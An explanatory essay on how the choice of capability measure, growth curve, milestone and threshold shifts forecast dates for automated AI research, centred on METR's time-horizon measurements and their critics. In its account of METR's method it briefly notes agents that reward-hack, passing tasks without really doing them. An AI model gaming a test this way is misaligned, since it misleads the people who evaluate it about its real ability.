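# How the choice of capability measure changes forecast dates for automated AI research

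## From a capability trend to a forecast date

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Much recent work on them concerns the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the coding, then the choice of experiments, and eventually everything else that people at AI companies do to make the next system better. Forecasters care about this because progress would no longer have to wait for human researchers if an AI system could design its own successor without human help, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

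Forecasters have no earlier cases of automated AI research from which to estimate a date. Some survey experts, some weigh the arguments and use their judgement, and others extend a trend. To extend a trend, they plot a measure of AI capability against time, continue the line until it reaches a level they take to mean that research is automated, and read off the date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method. The group, which had published a scenario called *AI 2027* that April, guesses that quantitative extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, wrote that he did not trust the model very far on dates, but used it because he trusted no other single method more.

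By late 2026, published forecast dates ran from 2027 to well past 2035. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI researchers able to replace the best human ones would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives late 2032 for near-complete automation. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR piece, also noted that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move a milestone from 2028 to 2049. The right response depends a good deal on which date is correct. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that companies urgently need to pause or slow their most advanced work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt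 and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, warns that if the shortest forecasts are correct, institutions will have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events may overtake it. So it matters whether 2027 and 2049 reflect different evidence about AI or different ways of measuring the same evidence.

### Four choices behind every date

Anyone who extends a capability trend to a forecast date chooses, explicitly or not, a unit, a curve, a milestone, and a threshold. The unit is the scale on which they measure capability. The curve is the shape they expect the trend to follow after the last measurement. The milestone is the event they are forecasting, and the threshold is the value on the scale at which they will say it has happened.

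A threshold is a value on a capability measure, such as 16 hours or 170 points, while a milestone is a situation inside a company, such as no longer needing its programmers. A forecast needs an argument that reaching the threshold would bring about the milestone, and that argument is often thin. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its starting point is to extend METR's trend and guess which value corresponds to full automation of coding.

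### The units, and what ties them to the world

The forecasts that follow rely mainly on four measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR maintains the best-known series of time horizons. A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the AI company Anthropic's own version, the AECI. An Arena rating is a score that the Arena website computes from people's votes between two models' answers to the same request. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a laboratory that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles its effective compute.

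These scales differ in whether a single reading means anything by itself. It does if the scale has an anchor, a fact that ties its readings to something outside the scale. Celsius is anchored because water freezes at 0 and boils at 100 at sea level, so a cook who has never seen another reading can still interpret 95. Chess ratings are unanchored. A rating of 2,000 indicates how a player will probably fare against other rated players, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not affect their games.

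The time horizon is an attractive measure because its unit, hours of human work, is based on how long people take to do real tasks. But those hours correspond less closely to ordinary work than one might think. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are the hours of a capable person who is new to the project, working on a self-contained task with a clear test of success. METR says explicitly that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but otherwise rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute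 horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Composite indices and Arena ratings have no such anchor, but forecasters can instead compare a measure's recent growth with its past growth. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained AECI points since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which it described as about two years of historical progress in one. This comparison is useful for describing speed, but it doesn't show what a model with a given score can do in a laboratory, which forecasters need to know to set a date for automated research.

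Effective compute does not directly describe ability, although computations can be counted and the efficiency part at least has a clear meaning. Kwa's model therefore needs a separate curve from effective compute to the share of research tasks an AI can do, and he names that link as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasts of this kind.

### The date formula

If a quantity doubles at a constant rate, the forecast date follows from three numbers and a starting point:

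date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current reading)

The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and the base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the current reading and the threshold. As an invented example, suppose today's best AI has a time horizon of 1 hour, the forecaster sets the threshold for the milestone at 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every 6 months. Getting from 1 hour to 16 takes 4 doublings (to 2, 4, 8, then 16), so the forecast date is 2 years away.

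The AI Futures Project published a calculation of the same form as a rough cross-check on its model. It extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies from about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, until it reached $100 trillion, which is close to the size of the world economy. That is a 5,000-fold increase, or 12.3 doublings. At that growth rate revenue doubles every 5.9 months, so the increase takes almost exactly six years, and the group's own date was the end of 2031. The group points out that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as general human-level AI, so even dollars, which are about as well anchored as a unit can be, do not provide a threshold.

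Two conditions come with the formula. It needs every doubling to take equally long. If later doublings come faster, which forecasters call superexponential growth, the date moves earlier, and the effect can be very large: with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a plain exponential put full coding automation five years later than his preferred superexponential did. The formula also needs a scale on which doubling makes sense. Doubling a chess rating means nothing in particular, and the same goes for Arena ratings and for an index that rises by a roughly constant number of points a year. There the forecaster subtracts where the formula divides:

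date = starting date + (threshold − current reading) ÷ points gained per year

### What a change of unit can move

The formula uses a current reading, a doubling time and a threshold, and a new unit can change any one of them without changing the other two. The effects in the invented example are as follows.

| What changes | Doublings left | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1 hour now, 16 needed, 6-month doubling) | 4 | 24 months |
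| Current reading is 4 hours | 2 | 12 months |
| Doubling time is 4 months | 4 | 16 months |
| Threshold is 64 hours | 6 | 36 months |

The starting level can depend on the tasks used, even when the unit is always hours of human work. METR regards readings on its own tasks as unreliable above 16 hours, so 16 hours is the highest starting point it would support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' success rate on the company's internal research tasks in October 2026 as 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for four to eight hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours. The gap between 2 and 16 hours is three doublings, or a year if the horizon doubles every four months.

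Growth rates can also differ between measures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on OpenAI's real work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. If that is right, real-work horizons start shorter and also grow more slowly, and the two effects compound to make the forecast date later. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

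In METR's data, the slope of the time horizon trend looks much more robust than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. That shift moves the forecast date by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, accumulates over every remaining doubling. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the longer tasks, which would bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

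The threshold is the least firmly grounded number in the forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he required for full coding automation from 3 years to 1 year, based on his impression of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, but based that change on new measurements. By the simple formula, the lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, and the shorter doubling time takes another month and a half off each remaining doubling. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months earlier, he had wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years. These are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at the shorter doubling time.

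Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, went further and doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone. They instead used coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The forecast then depends on which quantity is assumed to double. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated uplift minus one. Going from an uplift of 1.5 to 3 is one doubling of uplift but two doublings of uplift minus one, which rises from 0.5 to 2. With the same doubling time, the forecast for reaching an uplift of 3 is therefore twice as long.

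### The milestones

One of three milestones that recur in the forecasts is the Automated Coder (AC), which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Model, an AC must match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. People would still decide which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste in the model.

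A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) takes over that part too. Lifland and colleagues define it, roughly, as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In the December 2025 version of the model, a SAR must also meet the AC standard, so it cannot arrive before an AC.

Kwa instead forecasts when 99% of AI research and development will be automated. He treats coding and research taste as one body of tasks and tracks the share an AI can do. He uses 99% because the share in his model approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI does the automated tasks almost instantly, people can put all their time into the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1 ÷ (1 − share). The last few percentage points therefore matter a great deal. Kwa estimated a share between 25% and 50% for January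 2026, which gives a multiplier of 1.33 to 2, compared with 100 at a share of 99%.

Dates for different milestones are therefore not directly comparable. If one forecaster gives 2030 for an AC and another gives 2030 for a SAR, they disagree, because the second must expect an AC by then and probably sooner. If the first says 2029 and the second 2031, they may agree completely and expect two years between the events. A 99% date has no fixed position relative to these two milestones, though Kwa considers his relevant to when an AC or a SAR will arrive. In surveys, the definition alone can change the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and they report that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

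They also find that even with a fixed definition, people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. The SAR forecasts of November 2026 include a small disagreement of this kind about what will happen. The AI Futures forecasters thought a SAR was likely in 2027, while thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance slightly below 50%.

The forecast date for a single milestone also depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues forecast the SAR using several measures. Extending engineers' and researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in AI research taste gave July or September 2027. The full AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's latest estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, gave February 2027. These dates span well over a year, even though they come from one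 team in a single post. Several of the methods rely on the same investigation of Anthropic, so their errors are probably related, and the true spread between measures could be wider.

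## Extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete

Many forecasters who extend a trend to automated research start from METR's time horizons or check their results against them. METR published the first set in March 2025 to avoid a problem with ordinary benchmarks. Models soon answer almost every question on a benchmark correctly, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this left forecasters without the data to draw a long trend line. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts a ten-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

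Extrapolating task length only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is broadly true. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that human completion time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. It suggested that AI systems often had the skills for the individual steps but went wrong when they had to string many of them together.

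### How METR calculates a time horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (for three attempts, the cube root of the three times multiplied together), which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

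METR then tests the AI model as an agent, meaning the model combined with software that lets it run programs and use tools. It runs the agent six times on each task within a limit on time and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for reward hacks, meaning runs in which the agent passed without really doing the task.

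From the passes and fails, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ H)^s)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The exponent s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 4 hours and s is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a four-hour task and a 20% chance for a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour.

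METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR chose a straight line because it fitted the 2019 to 2025 data much better than the alternatives METR tried, but forecasters disagree about whether later growth will continue to follow a straight line.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long the AI itself works. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

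### The forecast of March 2025

Thomas Kwa, whose later timelines model came up above, and his colleagues at METR published the original analysis in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They proposed the 50% horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months (196 days in METR's more exact figure).

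"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" forecasts that, if its results carry over to real software work, AI will within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. The forecast uses the date formula given earlier. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 200 times the starting task length of 50 minutes, or 7.6 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, that takes a little over four years and ends in the spring of 2029.

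Many readers took this to mean that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts objected that the paper made no such forecast, since its tasks came almost entirely from software and related fields, where models were strongest.

The 196-day line was too slow as a forecast of METR's own measurements. It puts the horizon at just under 3 hours in early February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), two doublings above the line.

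### One series, several doubling times

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and released new estimates, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, then fitted the trend over three periods.

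| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (original readings for the oldest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times differ more between rows than between columns. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time on the new tasks, even though METR's measurement method is the same.

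The columns differ because the new tasks lowered the left end of the line and raised the right, making it steeper. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which sit near the start of the post-2023 series, fell by 35% and 57%. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. METR also switched testing software, but that accounted for little of the change. When it ran the new tasks on both systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes on one and 57 on the other.

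Starting from a task length of 12 hours on 5 February 2026, it would take 3.8 doublings to reach a work-month of 167 hours and 7.4 to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. The forecast date for each depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | TH1.1, from 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 110 days | Original tasks, from 2024 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
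| 131 days | TH1.1, from 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | Either, from 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

So the work-year date moves by 26 months depending on which models the fit includes. The work-month date, which is about half as many doublings away, moves by 13 months.

The argument for using the longer doubling period is that it averages over several changes in how companies built models, and more will probably come. The argument for the shorter one is that something changed around 2024 and forecasters should extend the current trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports a version of the first argument. It estimates growth of about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 110 days, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post attributes the faster rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and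 a program rewards its correct answers. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, and the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted these subjects, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such a check. The 89-day figure may therefore not apply to research in general, although it may still be the right rate for METR's own tasks, which a program also scores.

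### The update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the suite had too few hard tasks left to measure the best models well. A logistic curve needs both successes and failures to fix the 50% point, and these models were failing too few tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Its 50% point was estimated at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR distrusts estimates above 16 hours because of this kind of uncertainty.

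METR had already noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks driving its original calculation took people 8 hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. On 20 November it published the results of that work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended ones.

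The headline figures come from press reports. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up, because 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the TH1.1 doubling times from 2023 and from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 doubling time from 2023.

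OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Counting a work week as 40 hours, a work-month is 2.1 doublings beyond the model's time horizon and a work-year is 5.6. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, those thresholds fall in April 2027 and May 2028. The work-year date is only a month later than the table's date for a 110-day doubling time, even though the two start from different models and different tasks. Starting from Astra, the other doubling times give work-year dates from January 2028 to September 2029, a range of 20 months, down from 26.

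The new reading also provides a rough test of the old fits. Extrapolating from 12 hours in February gives an early September horizon of 62 hours with a doubling time of 89 days, 45 hours with 110 days, 36 hours with 131 days and 25 hours with 196 days. The new reading of about 40 hours falls between the two middle predictions, which counts somewhat against both the fastest and the slowest fit. This evidence is weak because the February reading could easily have been off by a factor of two, and the September one is a rounded figure from another suite.

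### Fifty per cent or eighty

All the dates so far use the length of task that AI completes half the time. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is a low bar, because the main problem with current AI is reliability, which a chart of 50% success does not address. He also points out that models still had plenty of room to improve at 80% success even when the tasks were no longer hard enough to test them at 50%.

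A model's time horizon can be much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR originally measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Naam reads about 4 hours from the 80% chart, against about 16 hours at 50%. That gap is two doublings, or more if the 50% horizon was above 16 hours.

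METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends have very similar slopes, so changing the success rate mostly changes the starting point. At a doubling time of 110 days, a gap of two doublings between the 50% and 80% horizons adds seven months to the date, and a gap of 3.4 doublings adds a year. A forecast of a work-year horizon at 50% in April 2028 therefore implies one at 80% between December 2028 and May 2029. Kokotajlo's one-year threshold for full coding automation is an 80% horizon, so reading its date from the 50% trend gives a date that is too early.

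Few companies would put an employee in sole charge of a system that fails one time in five, so 80% may be too low as well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. With s at 1 in the logistic formula, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under ten minutes. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a flatter curve, which would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from most of the data.

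On the other hand, a laboratory might manage with a 50% success rate if it could easily check results and rerun the failures. How much this helps depends on whether an agent fails at random. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs would eventually solve the mixed third, raising success from about half to two-thirds, but would not help with the tasks that the agent always failed.

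### Witkin's objections

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. His three main complaints concern the people used to set the task times, answers that models may have seen in training, and the realism of the tasks.

Witkin's strongest criticism is of the human completion times, which the whole chart uses as its units. Most of them come from HCAST, a set of tasks that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. Its developers recruited testers mainly through METR employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin says no one can generalise from three people from the same professional networks to software engineers at large.

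Witkin is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative, but METR does not claim to measure the average engineer. It describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of them from leading universities, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the testers were new to each project. Witkin also objects that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work. But the bonuses he lists encouraged faster work. Everyone who finished got a bonus equal to the pay for half the average completion time, and the fastest tester got another equal to the pay for the full average. On a four-hour task, taking an extra hour earned one hour's pay but risked losing a bonus worth four hours' pay. About three people competed for that bonus, so the two incentives roughly cancel out.

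ErnestScribbler's re-analysis found that the errors barely affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler also tested a bias in the opposite direction from the one Witkin suspects. METR leaves out attempts in which people failed, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. At 3.6 months per doubling, that brings the forecast dates forward by one to two months.

The human times for the long tasks are a bigger worry, especially in TH1.1. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks in the original suite but only 5 of 31 in TH1.1, and it estimated the rest. An error only in the long times would change the slope of the trend line, whereas a uniform error in all the times would just shift it up or down. Going from GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes 7.7 doublings, or one every 138 days. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were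 twice the true times, Opus 4.6's time horizon should be 6 hours and the doubling time 158 days. The work-year date would then move from November 2028 to September 2029.

Witkin's second complaint is that models may have seen the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, and he estimates that almost two-thirds of those METR used carry some risk of contamination. This could have raised scores unevenly, and its effect on a forecast depends on how it changed over time. If every model had memorised about the same share of answers, the measured horizons would be too long but the slope would be right. The slope would be too steep if newer models had memorised more. METR has since removed or rewritten some tasks, but mostly because they were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored, which are separate problems.

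METR and Witkin agree on most of the facts about how realistic METR's tasks are. The tasks have a single right answer that a program can check, rarely penalize a single mistake, and don't involve working with anyone else. METR scored them for messiness on a 16-point scale, and Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. He would have made that the main result. METR accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks, and in later work found that success fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

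Still, the 30% ceiling applied to models from early 2025 and earlier, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show how quickly the rate is rising. Witkin's point affects what a forecaster can conclude when METR's trend line reaches a given task length more than it affects the line's slope.

### What length would count as automated research

Second Thoughts gives the best argument for a one-month threshold. Few jobs require anyone to plan or carry out a single piece of work that takes longer, so an AI that could do anything a person could do remotely in a month would be ready to automate much of the economy. Marcus would set the threshold higher, at least for software, because an engineer may oversee projects that last for months or years. Raising it from a work-month to a work-year adds 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months at the latest rate.

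Both thresholds wrongly assume that METR's hours are the hours a research company would count. Naam writes that someone who already knows a field could finish some of METR's tasks in as little as a tenth of the recorded time. If that were true of every task, a 2,000-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider 200 hours, and AI would need a horizon of 20,000 hours to match a year of an insider's work. That would add 3.3 doublings and move the forecast from May 2028 to May 2029.

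Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies gives a bigger adjustment. He estimates that at 80% success, AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that other forecasters had inferred for METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long. If the ratio stayed fixed, forecasters would have to raise their thresholds by about five doublings, which would add a year and a half to their forecasts at 3.6 months per doubling. He thinks the gap is growing, which would require a larger adjustment.

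One could also argue for a lower threshold. A company does not need an AI that can carry out a year-long project in one go if it can divide the project into week-long pieces and combine the results. Programmers routinely work this way, so a horizon of a few weeks might be enough to automate most of the coding. But somebody has to choose the pieces, notice when one is the wrong thing to build, and change the plan, and this is a large part of research. If people still do that work, the company will have automated much of its labour but not research.

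The messiness scores suggest that a longer time horizon would not be enough to show that AI can automate research. In the March 2025 paper, the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench (a set of AI research tasks of eight hours or more) averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models could therefore go from a work-week to a work-year on tasks like these without METR having tested them on anything as messy as writing a paper. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a work-year has to assume that success on long, tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. The November update gives some reason to doubt this, since the models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding.

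## Exponential, superexponential and flattening curves

The dates in the last section are all based on a constant doubling time for the time horizon, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster who accepts METR's measurements, starts from the same 12 hours on 5 February 2026 and chooses the same threshold can still get a different date by expecting the doublings to speed up or slow down.

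### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project's superexponential curve needs one extra number, d, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes T days, the next takes T × (1 − d), the one after that T × (1 − d)², and so on. Adding up n of them gives:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − d)^n) ÷ d

Because (1 − d)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, infinitely many doublings take only T ÷ d.

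Suppose T is 110 days and d is 0.1, so the doublings take 110 days, 99 days, 89 days and so on. The 7.4 doublings from 12 hours to a work-year then take 595 days, ending in September 2027. If every doubling took 110 days, they would take 812 days, ending in April 2028. Infinitely many of the shrinking doublings would take 1,100 days in total, so the curve passes every finite threshold by February 2029.

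A negative d makes each doubling longer than the last. The table uses the same start and first doubling of 110 days throughout.

| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | February 2027 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Work-year | September 2027 | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| 10 work-years | February 2028 | April 2029 | June 2031 |
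| 125 work-years | June 2028 | June 2030 | November 2034 |
| No limit | February 2029 | Never | Never |

The choice of curve changes the forecast date by about three months if a one-month horizon is enough, but by more than six years if the threshold is 125 work-years. The exact size of d also matters more for longer horizons. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 moves the date for a one-work-year horizon from December 2027 to July 2027, but it moves the date when the horizon becomes infinite by four years, from February 2032 to February 2028.

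The AI Futures Project applies d to effective compute rather than to time, so each doubling of the horizon needs less extra effective compute than the last. It also assumes that AI speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The horizon in its models therefore doubles faster over calendar time even when d is zero.

### Whether the horizon must become infinite

The main argument for a superexponential curve comes from METR's March 2025 paper. An AI that could complete every task expert humans can, with at least 80% success, would have an infinite 80% time horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any task length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so if anyone builds such an AI, the trend must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

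The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adopts this argument and explains that an infinite horizon requires only that the AI can do every task people can finish, however long it takes them. Many people find an infinite horizon absurd because they think some task will always be too hard for any machine, but the scale doesn't cover tasks that people can't finish. Unlike METR, the group also requires the AI to finish as quickly as a typical human at the company would and to use no more than a proportionate share of the computing power.

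Lifland, who wrote that part of the response, tests the idea by imagining human programmers who work 100 times faster. If an ordinary programmer has a chance p of completing a task in the time allowed, the fast one can try 100 times and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100. That exceeds 80% when p is above about 1.6%. Speed alone would then give an infinite horizon, if the attempts are independent and the programmer can tell which one worked. Lifland is unsure how far real tasks meet these conditions.

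The argument shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually. The group accepts that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, but it expects a more gradual change. It reasons that long projects depend on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, whereas short tasks depend more on scattered pieces of knowledge. An AI that improves at planning should therefore improve at many long tasks at once.

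Lifland tried to quantify this effect by estimating how hard various jumps in task length are and calculating the value of d they implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 0.07, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.3. He guesses that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. The group chose a median of 0.08 for its next model, partly because 0.3 fitted past measurements badly. Lifland based his estimates on impressions of his own programming work and calls them weak evidence, though he thinks little better exists.

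A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI could surpass any one person with a long but finite horizon. A software engineer might spend ten years of a forty-year career engineering software, so an 80% horizon of ten years would already be enough. Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans, and their ratings are still finite.

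Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which performance rises with the time spent on a task. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people gain more from each extra hour, and the AI's horizon is the point where they catch up. If the AI learns to gain as much from an extra hour as people do, people never catch up. The reader replied that nobody's performance rises in a straight line forever. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that the conclusion still holds when the lines are curved. He also accepted that an exponential with a lower threshold was a reasonable view.

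That concession matters because a lower threshold can offset a slower curve. In the table, doublings of equal length reach one work-year in April 2028, and progressively shorter doublings reach 125 work-years in June 2028. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date to within two months while assuming different curves and thresholds that differ by a factor of 125.

### What the readings can show

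Measurements can't yet settle the question because the two curves separate slowly. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and the first doubling takes 110 days, doublings of equal length give a horizon of 45 hours by GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, while doublings that each take 10% less time than the last give 48 hours. The curves will not differ by a factor of two until May 2027. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error bars on a single reading at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models.

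In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted METR's task results for all the models together, using four shapes. These included a straight line on the logarithmic chart, an upward-bending quadratic and a curve that levels off, and all four fitted equally well. The straight line gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years, and the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032.

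Small errors in METR's analysis can also make the growth curve appear to bend. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in METR's regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. An error that inflates the newest horizons most makes growth appear to accelerate, and 20% is well over the gap between 45 and 48 hours.

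The AI Futures Project largely agrees about the data. It thinks past readings look slightly superexponential but gives this evidence little weight and relies on the conceptual arguments instead. Someone who doubts those arguments has little reason to prefer d = 0.08 to d = 0.

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

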